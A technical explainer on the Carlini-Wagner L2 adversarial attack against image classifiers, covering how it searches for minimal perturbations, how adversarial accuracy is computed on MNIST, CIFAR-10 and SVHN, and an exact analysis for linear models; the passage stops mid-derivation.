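# Carlini-Wagner L2 attacks on linear, LeNet and ResNet classifiers: adversarial accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

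## What are the classifiers, the datasets and adversarial accuracy?

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack (the C&W attack) searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built it to test defensive distillation, a training method that had apparently cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried. The method is still used as a benchmark, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as more powerful than one-step attacks but requiring more computation.

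Researchers often summarize the results of an attack with adversarial accuracy, which is roughly the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the attack. This is a reasonable summary when the attack has a fixed limit on how much it can change an image. The C&W attack has no such limit, so the same run can give quite different accuracies depending on how they are calculated.

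### Adversarial examples and distances

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning system give a wrong answer. For images, the usual definition also requires the alteration to be small. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write this as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, D a measure of distance and ε the limit. The limit reflects an assumption that, to a person, a change that small leaves the image's true class unchanged.

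Each classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so the classifier mislabels an image when the margin is negative. The C&W attack assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights and can therefore compute how a small change in each pixel would affect each logit.

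A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks in 2016, choosing the target at random, or trying every wrong class and reporting the easiest or the hardest. They regarded an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the closest result. Untargeted attacks are the natural choice for measuring accuracy, since any wrong label counts as an error. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) uses untargeted attacks and covers all three datasets and all three kinds of classifier discussed below.

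Two distances matter here. With δ for the change and pixels scaled from 0 to 1,

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

L2 combines the changes across the whole image, while L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both. Shifting all 784 pixels of a greyscale image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 but an L2 distance of 2.8. On a colour image with 3,072 values, shifting every value by 8/255, a common L∞ limit, gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. A limit in one distance therefore has no fixed equivalent in the other, and any comparison depends on the number of pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalises L2 by the number of pixels, so the limit of 0.005 it lists for one MNIST defence is not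 0.005 on the unnormalised scale used above.

### The three datasets

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the images as essentially binary and points out that people can still read a digit after every pixel has changed by 0.25.

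CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), with 6,000 in each. The standard split reserves 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values.

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. It has 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and about 531,000 easier extra images. Each is a 32 × 32 colour image, so it again has 3,072 values, and parts of the neighbouring digits often show at the edges. SVHN is a useful third dataset because it shares its ten labels with MNIST and its image format with CIFAR-10.

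### The three classifiers

The linear model is the simplest of the three and has no hidden layers. It multiplies the pixel vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and passes the resulting logits z = Wx + b to the softmax. Each class has in effect one template, and its logit measures how well the image matches that template. The model has 7,850 parameters on MNIST and 30,730 on each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly, is typically around 90% on MNIST, only about 40% on CIFAR-10, and usually lower still on SVHN.

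LeNet is a family of small convolutional networks that Yann LeCun and colleagues developed at Bell Laboratories between 1988 and 1998, originally to read digits on post and cheques. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, so the same few weights detect a stroke or an edge wherever it occurs. The best-known version, LeNet-5, applies six 5 × 5 filters, shrinks the resulting maps by pooling neighbouring values, applies a second convolution with sixteen filters, pools again, and finishes with layers of 120, 84 and 10 units. It has about 60,000 parameters, of which about 48,000 are in the 120-unit layer. Later users have generally adopted a softmax output and newer activation functions, so "LeNet" in a recent paper tends to mean a small network of this general shape rather than the exact 1998 design. Networks of this size reach about 99% accuracy on MNIST; the five-layer one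 that Athalye and colleagues used as their standard reached 99.3%. They can be expected to reach roughly 60 to 70% on CIFAR-10 and somewhat under 90% on SVHN.

ResNets came out of a puzzle about depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one even on its own training data, although the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and passed the signal through its extra layers unchanged. Their remedy was to make passing the signal through the default. A residual block computes

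$$y = F(x) + x,$$

where F is usually two convolutional layers and the "+ x" is a shortcut around them. If the best thing for a block to do is nothing, training only has to push F towards zero.

ResNet-18 has eighteen layers with weights: an initial convolution, eight blocks of two 3 × 3 convolutions each, and a final linear layer. The number of filters doubles in stages from 64 to 512, and the network has about 11 million parameters. It was designed for ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, and its first two operations would shrink a 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8 before the first block. People training it on CIFAR-10 or SVHN therefore usually replace those operations with a single 3 × 3 convolution that keeps the full size. With that change, its clean test accuracy is typically 93 to 95% on CIFAR-10, around 96% on SVHN and over 99% on MNIST.

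"ResNet on CIFAR-10" does not fully identify a classifier. It could mean a ResNet-18 or one of the much thinner networks that He and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. Their 20-layer network has 270,000 parameters and an error of 8.75%, and their 110-layer network has an error of 6.43%.

None of this changes how one runs the C&W attack, which needs only the logits and their gradients. All three classifiers supply both.

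### From an attack to an accuracy

Two other attacks are useful for comparison. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step, changing every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss, the quantity that training tries to lower. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within ε of the original if it has moved too far. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the basis of adversarial training, in which the attack alters each batch of training images before the network learns from it. An undefended classifier has had only ordinary training.

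FGSM and PGD take a perturbation limit ε as an input, and the resulting accuracy applies only to that limit. The C&W attack has no ε to set, as Goibert and Dohmatob note. It minimises the size of the change together with a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. For each image, it returns an adversarial example and its distance from the original, or nothing if the search fails. An accuracy must then be calculated from these results, which can be done in more than one way.

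Suppose someone runs the attack on six images.

| Image | Label before the attack | L2 distance of the example found | Correct with no distance limit? | Correct at distance 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | none needed | no | no |
| B | right | 0.1 | no | no |
| C | right | 0.3 | no | no |
| D | right | 0.8 | no | yes |
| E | right | 2.0 | no | yes |
| F | right | search failed | yes | yes |

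Clean accuracy is 5/6. Accuracy with no distance limit, which counts an image as lost if the attack succeeded at any distance, is 1/6. Accuracy at distance 0.5 is 3/6, because the changes to D and E exceed that limit. If the calculation includes only images that were classified correctly before the attack, this last result becomes 3/5. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers require the original image to be correctly classified and others do not. The choice of denominator makes little difference for a ResNet on MNIST but a very large difference for a linear model on CIFAR-10, which misclassifies more than half of the test images before any attack.

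A single run of the Carlini-Wagner attack is enough to plot accuracy against distance for every limit, by sorting the images by distance and moving a threshold along the list. Accuracy is 4/6 at distance 0.2, 2/6 at distance 1, and 1/6 from distance 2 onwards. Plain PGD needs a new run for each point on the curve.

All of these figures are upper bounds. The attack found an adversarial example for image D at distance 0.8, but a better search might have found one at 0.4, and F might also have one that close. The true accuracy at distance 0.5 is therefore at most 3/6.

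Papers can instead report the distances. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) gives accuracy for L∞ attacks and the median distance for L2 attacks. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) gives the average L2 distance that the C&W attack needed on its undefended networks: 0.96 on MNIST, 0.32 on SVHN and 0.42 on CIFAR-10. Each average is over 1,000 correctly classified test images.

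Failed searches cause problems here too, but the problems are at least visible. In the example, the mean over the four successes is 0.8, but it leaves out F, which may be the hardest image. The median is more robust because it can include F. If F's distance is treated as infinite, the median over the five initially correct images is still 0.8. The median stops being usable only when the attack fails on more than half of the images.

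### Why an unlimited attack should leave nothing

Accuracy with no distance limit gives almost no information about the classifier, although it looks like the most demanding of these measures because the attacker can change the input by any amount.

With no limit on distance, every correctly labelled image x has an adversarial example, provided the classifier gives some other image x* a different label. The change δ = x* − x turns x into x* and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. A perfect search would therefore reduce the accuracy to exactly zero for both a linear model and a ResNet, with or without adversarial training. The only exception is a classifier that gives every image the same label. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" has 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and no attack can lower it.

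The zero also doesn't imply a fault in the classifier. If the attacker replaces a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7 and the classifier answers "7", the answer is correct for the new picture but counts as an error because it is compared with the old label.

No two MNIST images can be more than √784 = 28 apart in L2, and no two CIFAR-10 or SVHN images more than about 55.4. Real images are much closer together. Carlini and colleagues report that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with another label is less than 9, so a claimed median robustness above 9 on MNIST has to be wrong. They also point out that an L∞ change of at most 0.5 per pixel can turn any image into the same solid grey square. The classifier gives that square only one label, so its accuracy at that limit cannot beat guessing.

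If accuracy stays above zero under an unlimited attack, the images still classified correctly are therefore ones on which the search failed. The search may have run out of steps or given too little weight to misclassification, or the gradients may not have led toward an adversarial example. In the six-image example, the accuracy of 1/6 comes from image F alone. Athalye and colleagues treat nonzero accuracy as a sign that the attack is performing badly and needs improving. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting distance instead of success rate for unlimited attacks, or else stating a distance threshold and counting anything beyond it as a failure.

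The check is also easy to run on attacks with a limit, by raising the limit and seeing whether accuracy falls to zero. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that a defended classifier's accuracy under PGD falls from 43.65% at an L∞ limit of 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255. By contrast, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) reports that the developers of AI-Guardian, another defence, put the success rate of attacks at no more than 30% even with an L∞ limit of 2.0. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1.0 is already enough to turn any image into any other, and a working attack would have succeeded every time. A better attack later reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% at a limit of 0.25.

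## How does the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack search for a small change?

Carlini and Wagner start from a constrained problem. For a target class t, it is

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad C(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n,$$

where C(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x, and n is the number of pixel values. The second condition keeps every pixel in its valid range. In the untargeted version, the condition on the label is C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label.

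Gradient descent can't search directly for a small change that alters the label, because almost every tiny change to an image leaves the label the same until, at some point, it jumps. The attack therefore replaces the condition on the label with a penalty that changes gradually. It also rewrites the pixels in a form that keeps them within their range.

### From a condition to a penalty

Suppose f is a function of the image that is zero or less when the attack has succeeded and positive otherwise. The attack can then minimise

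$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where the trade-off constant c sets the weight of misclassification relative to distance. The general idea was not new. Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples for image classifiers, had minimised a similar sum. Their f was the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a class, which is also the usual training loss.

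Carlini and Wagner's f uses the logits instead. Writing Z_i(x′) for the logit of class i on the altered image x′, the targeted and untargeted versions are

$$f_{\text{targeted}}(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big),$$

$$f_{\text{untargeted}}(x')=\max\Big(Z_y(x')-\max_{i\neq y} Z_i(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

The 2016 paper gives only the targeted formula. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) gives both the targeted and untargeted formulas, as part of a more general attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Setting that extra penalty to zero reduces the problem to the C&W one.

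The first term inside the untargeted formula is the logit margin. Suppose the largest logits for an image of a 3 are 8 for "3" and 6 for "5". The margin is 2, so with κ = 0 the loss is also 2, and each unit decrease in the margin reduces the total objective by c. Once "5" has the larger logit, the loss stays at zero and only the distance term has a slope. Minimizing that term moves the image back towards the original until the margin is almost positive again. The search therefore tends to stay near the boundary between the two labels, where the closest adversarial example is.

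The confidence parameter κ moves the stopping point past the boundary. With κ = 5, the loss keeps pushing the image until the logit for "5" exceeds the logit for "3" by five. The resulting image is farther from the original, but it is more strongly misclassified and so more likely to fool a different classifier. Carlini and Wagner tested this with two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one network to the other rose roughly linearly as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

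For measuring accuracy, κ should be zero, as it was in their main results. A positive κ increases the distances for no benefit. It can also create failures, because Carlini's released code, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), doesn't count an image as a success if it is misclassified by less than κ. κ is also in units of logits, so the same value can be much harder to reach on one classifier than on another.

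### Keeping the pixels in range

An ordinary gradient step can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to deal with this.

Projected gradient descent takes a step and then clips any pixel that has left the valid range. This can work badly with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps, because clipping changes the image after the optimiser has updated it. Clipped gradient descent leaves the variables unbounded and clips them only when calculating the loss. But a variable far above 1 then has a gradient of zero, which gives the search no indication that lowering it might help.

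The published attack uses a change of variables. It replaces each pixel by

$$x'_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)$$

and searches over w. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel: w = 0 is mid-grey and w = 2 is 0.98. No clipping is necessary, and any standard optimiser will do. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam got there much faster.

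Adam scales its steps using running averages of each variable's gradient and squared gradient. A variable whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether that gradient is large or small. This helps because tanh is almost flat at its ends, which makes the gradients there very small. A black pixel corresponds to w = −∞, so the code shrinks the pixel values very slightly before converting them, and black starts at about w = −7.6. Even so, at a learning rate of 0.01, such a pixel takes roughly 560 steps to reach w = −2, where its value is still only 0.018. Most of an MNIST image is black, so a search of a hundred steps can barely change the background.

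### The search over c

If c is too small, the distance term outweighs the f term and the image stops moving before its label changes. For any c above a critical value, which can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier, the best solution is the closest adversarial example, but gradient descent doesn't always find it. With a large c, the first steps follow the steepest decrease in f and nearly ignore distance, so the search can settle on an adversarial example that is farther away than necessary.

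Carlini and Wagner saw both effects when they ran the attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but the distances grew at those higher values. They recommend using the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. This rule gave a distance within 5% of that from the best c for each image in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

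The right c varies from image to image, so the attack searches for it. Carlini's code starts at 0.001 and multiplies by ten until an attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. If the smallest c that works for an image is 0.3, the nine default steps try 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.269 and 0.297. Only 1, 0.55 and 0.325 succeed, so the final interval runs from 0.297 to 0.325.

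Each of those steps is a complete run of Adam, with up to 10,000 iterations, so one image can take 90,000 gradient calculations, which makes the attack slow. Carlini and Wagner say it is 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 attacks, though it still takes no more than a few minutes per image. Much of the work may be unnecessary, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents another implementation, suggests fixing c to save time. This removes the search, so an image that needed a larger c will look robust.

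### Starting points and rounding

Gradient descent can get stuck at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. The attack in the 2016 paper therefore also runs it from several random starting points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, since nothing outside it could be an improvement.

The search also treats pixel values as continuous, but a stored image has only 256 levels per value. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the result to whole levels. If the rounded image is no longer adversarial, they repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. This repair never failed in their experiments.

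Rounding affects this attack more than cruder ones. An FGSM attack that changes every pixel by 0.1 moves each one by about 25 levels, so a rounding error of half a level makes little difference. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, their attack changed images by an average L2 distance of 0.33 for random targets. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a colour image, that is only about 1.5 levels per value.

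Carlini's L2 file includes neither the random starts nor the rounding. People who use it unmodified run a slightly different attack from the paper's, and may measure distances to images that an ordinary image file could not store.

### The algorithm in full

The following is the untargeted attack with the default settings of Carlini's code. Lines marked "paper" are the additional steps from the 2016 paper.

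```
Input:    image x (pixels from 0 to 1), correct label y, logits Z
Settings: κ = 0, 9 values of c, 10,000 iterations, learning rate 0.01

 1  w0 ← arctanh(0.9999995 · (2x − 1))
 2  low ← 0,  high ← infinity,  c ← 0.001
 3  best ← none,  best_distance ← infinity
 4  repeat 9 times:
 5      w ← w0,  reset Adam,  success ← no
 6      repeat 10,000 times:
 7          x' ← (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
 8          m  ← Z_y(x') − largest other logit of x'
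 9          if m < −κ:
10              success ← yes
11              if x' is closer to x than best_distance:
12                  best ← x',  best_distance ← distance from x to x'
13          loss ← (distance from x to x')² + c · max(m, −κ)
14          w ← Adam step that lowers the loss
15      (paper) repeat lines 6–14 from random points near x
16      if success: high ← c
17      otherwise:  low ← c
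18      if high is finite: c ← (low + high) / 2
19      otherwise:         c ← 10 · c
20  (paper) round best to whole pixel levels; repair it if necessary
21  return best
```

For a targeted attack, line 8 instead subtracts the target class's logit from the largest other logit. Lines 11 and 12 keep the successful adversarial example closest to the original input, across all iterations and all values of c.

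If line 12 never runs, the returned image depends on the implementation, which can affect the reported accuracy. Carlini's code returns an array of zeros, which is a solid grey square on its pixel scale of −0.5 to 0.5. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that returns the original image. Simply classifying the returned images and counting the correct labels would score a failed search as a correct classification with the toolbox, but usually as an error with Carlini's code, because the classifier gives the grey square the same label every time. The toolbox also replaces Adam with gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, so the two implementations can find different examples even with the same number of iterations.

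### Comparing the losses

Carlini and Wagner chose their loss by experiment. They tested seven candidates for f with each of the three ways of keeping pixels in range on 1,000 MNIST instances, using 20 search steps over c and 10,000 Adam iterations per step. The network had four convolutional layers and an accuracy of 99.5%.

The table gives the mean L2 distances for randomly chosen target classes. Where some attacks failed, the percentage that succeeded is in brackets, and the mean covers only the successful attacks.

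| Loss | What it is based on | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| f2 | gap between the largest other probability and the target's | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3 | smoothed version of f2 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4 | shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
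| f5 | logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
| f6 | gap between the largest other logit and the target's | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| f7 | smoothed version of f6 | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

The attack uses f6 with the change of variables. Its mean of 3.47 is about 20% below the 4.35 for cross-entropy. f3 has the same mean as f6, but it failed on more than half of the instances, presumably the harder ones, so the two means are not equivalent. Carlini and Wagner describe cross-entropy as the worst of the seven losses, which is accurate only if the three that often failed are excluded.

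How the attack kept pixels in range made less difference. Projected descent was less than 2% better than the change of variables for f6, while clipped descent was 18% worse. The losses ranked the same on CIFAR-10. These distances are useful mainly for comparing the methods with each other, since the same paper's final evaluation gives a distance of 1.76 for random targets on MNIST.

According to the README for the released code, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), users should supply a model without the softmax. If someone supplies probabilities by accident, the code calculates f2 rather than f6 and, given the results for f2, will probably fail on many images. The output would not show that this mistake was why the classifier seemed so robust.

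### Why one value of c does not suit cross-entropy

Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example (correlation above 0.9 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10). The softmax turns this rise into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. A loss that follows this curve has almost no gradient at the original image and a large one near the boundary. They measured average gradients of about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

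No fixed c works both where the loss gradient is tiny and near the boundary. The squared distance pulls the image back with a gradient of size 2‖δ‖, so for the image to move even a distance of 1 where the loss has a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, c has to be about two million. Near the boundary, that same c produces a push of about a million against a pull of 2, so the distance term has almost no effect and the search overshoots. When Carlini and Wagner searched for c using f4, the average value they found was about a million.

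The f6 loss avoids this because it uses the logits before the softmax distorts them. Its gradient is similar in size at the original image and at the decision boundary, so a value of c large enough to start changing the image is still reasonable at the boundary.

The explanation clearly fits f4, which uses the target's probability. Whether it fits cross-entropy depends on which class the loss refers to. An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct class. With two classes and a logit margin of m, the slope of that loss is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is about one in a million at m = 14 and one half at the boundary, similar to the measured values. But a targeted attack can instead lower the cross-entropy of the target class, whose slope is close to 1 at the start and one half at the boundary. A single c should work quite well in that case.

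It's unclear which class f1 used, because the paper's formula has the target class as its subscript but the text below it refers to the correct class. The formula for f5 also appears to have a misprint, since it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If the intended formula was −log(2F), with F the target's probability, then f5 is the target-class cross-entropy plus a constant. It did nearly as well as f6, as expected from the slopes. So the safest conclusion is that losses with vanishing gradients are hard to balance, not that every use of cross-entropy is bad.

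### How the attack broke defensive distillation

Defensive distillation causes a more extreme case of vanishing gradients. It trains one network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T, then trains a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels. The second network is then used with T = 1. The drop in attack success to about 0.5% mentioned earlier was on MNIST with T = 100. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which introduced the method, reports a smaller drop on CIFAR-10 at the same temperature, from 87.89% to 5.11%.

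A network can compensate for the division by making its logits T times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the average size of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) at 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it, about 83 times larger. When T is set back to 1, a gap of 2 between two logits becomes roughly 200, and the softmax gives the losing class a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds both this probability and the gradient to zero. Attacks that use the probabilities then have no gradient to follow, although adversarial examples still exist.

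That short paper showed this by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax. With that change and two other small ones, an attack that alters as few pixels as possible succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images.

The C&W attack needs no such repair because it never uses the softmax, and if the logits are a hundred times larger, the search over c can settle on a value a hundred times smaller. An older attack, JSMA, has a version that also uses the logits, but it failed on distilled networks. It adds up the changes to the logits of all the non-target classes, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. The C&W loss compares the target's logit only with the largest logit among the other classes.

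The attack still succeeded every time against distilled networks, but the average distance for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit of distillation marginal. That seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, though the changes to the images were still very small. On MNIST, they also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and distance. Adversarial examples made on an undistilled network also fooled a distilled one, with the success rate reaching 100% at κ = 40.

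### The other attack called "CW"

In many papers, the column labelled "CW" reports a different attack, which uses PGD to minimise the C&W loss on the logits (often called the margin loss) within a fixed distance limit. Mądry and colleagues (2017) used this version and labelled it "CW", or "CW+" for κ = 50. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) say in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* that most defence papers use it.

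| | C&W attack | PGD with the C&W loss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | minimised along with the loss | limited to ε in advance |
| Usual measure | L2 | L∞ |
| Pixel range | tanh change of variables | clipping |
| Steps | Adam | fixed size, using only the sign of each gradient |
| Trade-off constant c | searched for each image | none |
| Result for each image | a distance, or a failed search | success or failure at ε |

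Accuracy under the PGD version is accuracy at distance ε in the usual sense. It tends to be close to accuracy under plain PGD, because only the loss differs. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at an L∞ limit of 8/255, had 46.8% accuracy under "CW" with 30 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

The original attack can give a very different result. Fu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with heavy label smoothing, which moves some of the probability in the training targets from the correct class to the others. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 74.83% under 20-step PGD and 74.10% under PGD with the C&W loss. Under the original algorithm, with an L2 limit of 140/255 (about 0.55), accuracy fell to 37.83% when the search started from the original image and to 8.49% when it started from a black one. The limits use different distances, so the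 drop from 74% can't be attributed entirely to the algorithm. Comparing the two starting points is cleaner, and shows that many images that survived the first search did have adversarial examples within the limit. Fu and colleagues also kept c fixed at 0.1, so even 8.49% may be too high.

A "CW" result with an L∞ limit such as 8/255 therefore most likely comes from PGD with a margin loss. Carlini and Wagner also published an L∞ attack in 2016, but like their L2 attack, it searches for the smallest change and has no preset limit.

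## What does the attack find on a linear classifier?

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the smallest adversarial change, at least if pixels may take any value. One can therefore check the C&W attack against a known answer and calculate exactly which values of the trade-off constant c reach it. Confidence κ is zero throughout.

### The exact distance

A linear model's logit for class k is z_k = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is the template for that class. Suppose the model correctly labels an image as y. A change δ turns the gap between y and a wrong class k into

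$$(z_y-z_k)+(w_y-w_k)\cdot\delta.$$

For a δ of a given length, the gap shrinks most when δ points directly against w_y − w_k. It then falls by ‖w_y − w_k‖ per unit of distance, so the boundary with class k is (z_y − z_k)/‖w_y − w_k‖ away. The smallest change that reaches any boundary has length

$$D(x)=\min_{k\neq y}\frac{z_y-z_k}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}.$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives this formula and explains it geometrically. The images that the model labels y fill a region with flat sides, and D is the distance to the nearest side. The two logits are tied on that side, and any further step across it changes the label.

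The nearest boundary can belong to a class other than the runner-up. Suppose the logits for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 1 and 2, and class 1 is correct. Its logit is 2 higher than that of class 2 and 1 higher than that of class 3. If the weight differences have norms of 4 and 1, the distances to the boundaries are 2/4 = 0.5 for class 2 and 1/1 = 1.0 for class 3. The boundary with class 2 is closer, although class 3 is the runner-up.

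This can cause trouble for the untargeted C&W attack, because its loss depends only on the largest wrong logit. If the two weight differences are at right angles, moving towards class 3 doesn't change the gap with class 2. Plain gradient descent would go to the class 3 boundary and stay there, at twice the minimum distance. Separate targeted attacks on classes 2 and 3 would find both boundaries, and the closer one would be the correct result. For a linear model, the targeted objective is a convex function of the pixels, so it has no false minimum. The untargeted objective isn't convex, which is one reason untargeted attacks can be less accurate, as Carlini and Wagner warned.

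### What pixel limits change

The formula allows pixels to go below 0 or above 1. Requiring a valid image can increase the distance but never reduce it, and it can change which class is nearest.

Suppose an image has two pixels, a gap of 1 and a weight difference of (3, 4), which has norm 5. Without limits on pixel values, lowering the pixels by 0.12 and 0.16 closes the gap at a distance of 0.2. If the second pixel is already black, it cannot go lower, so the first must fall by 0.33. If the first pixel also started below 0.33, no valid image would reach this boundary.

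In the general solution, every pixel similarly moves in proportion to its weight difference. Any pixel that reaches its limit stays there, and the others continue until the gap closes. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) treats this as a convex problem. If no valid image reaches the boundary, its method uses the corner of the pixel range closest to the boundary.

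The correction probably matters most on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black and can't get much darker. If the blocked pixels account for half of the squared norm of the weight difference, and the rest stay within their limits, the distance grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The photographs in CIFAR-10 and SVHN have fewer pixels at the extremes, so the simple formula should be more accurate for them.

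### The smallest c that works

Consider a single wrong class, with logit margin m and gradient norm g = ‖w_y − w_k‖. The best direction is straight towards the boundary, so the only question is how far to go. After a distance s, the C&W objective is

$$s^2+c\cdot\max(m-gs,\,0).$$

Before the boundary, each extra unit of distance adds 2s to the first term and takes cg off the second. These balance at s = cg/2. If this point lies at or beyond the boundary, which is at s = m/g, the minimum is at the boundary itself. This happens when

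$$c\ge\frac{2m}{g^2}.$$

Any c above this value gives the same distance, m/g. In practice, the attack returns a misclassified image just past the boundary. With a smaller c, the image moves only cg/2 and keeps its correct label.

The following table compares two classifiers that give an image the same margin, m = 5, but have different gradients.

| | g = 10 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 2.5 |
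| Smallest c that works | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Distance moved with c = 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Margin left with c = 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Result with c = 1 | misclassified | still correct |

At c = 1 the attack fails on the second image, although an adversarial example exists at distance 2.5. The usual search over c would find this example, since it tries c = 10 after c = 1 fails.

Fixing c in effect imposes a distance limit of cg/2. With c = 1, that limit is 5 for the first classifier and 1 for the second. Comparing their accuracies at the same c therefore favors the classifier with the smaller gradients, because its distance limit is lower. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes an attack that avoids c by adjusting the distance limit directly, raising it while the image is still correctly classified and lowering it otherwise.

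Carlini and Wagner give a different condition, that c must be larger than 1/g. They derived it for the distance, but their final L2 attack uses the squared distance. Without the square, the critical value doesn't depend on the margin, and an image either reaches the boundary or doesn't move at all. The critical values in the example would be 0.1 and 0.5, so c = 1 would break both classifiers.

### Why the scale of the logits matters

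Now divide all the weights and biases of a linear model by ten. Every logit shrinks tenfold, but their order stays the same, so the model gives every possible image the same label as before. The margin and the gradient norm both shrink tenfold too, and the distance doesn't change:

$$\frac{m/10}{g/10}=\frac mg, \qquad \frac{2(m/10)}{(g/10)^2}=10\cdot\frac{2m}{g^2}.$$

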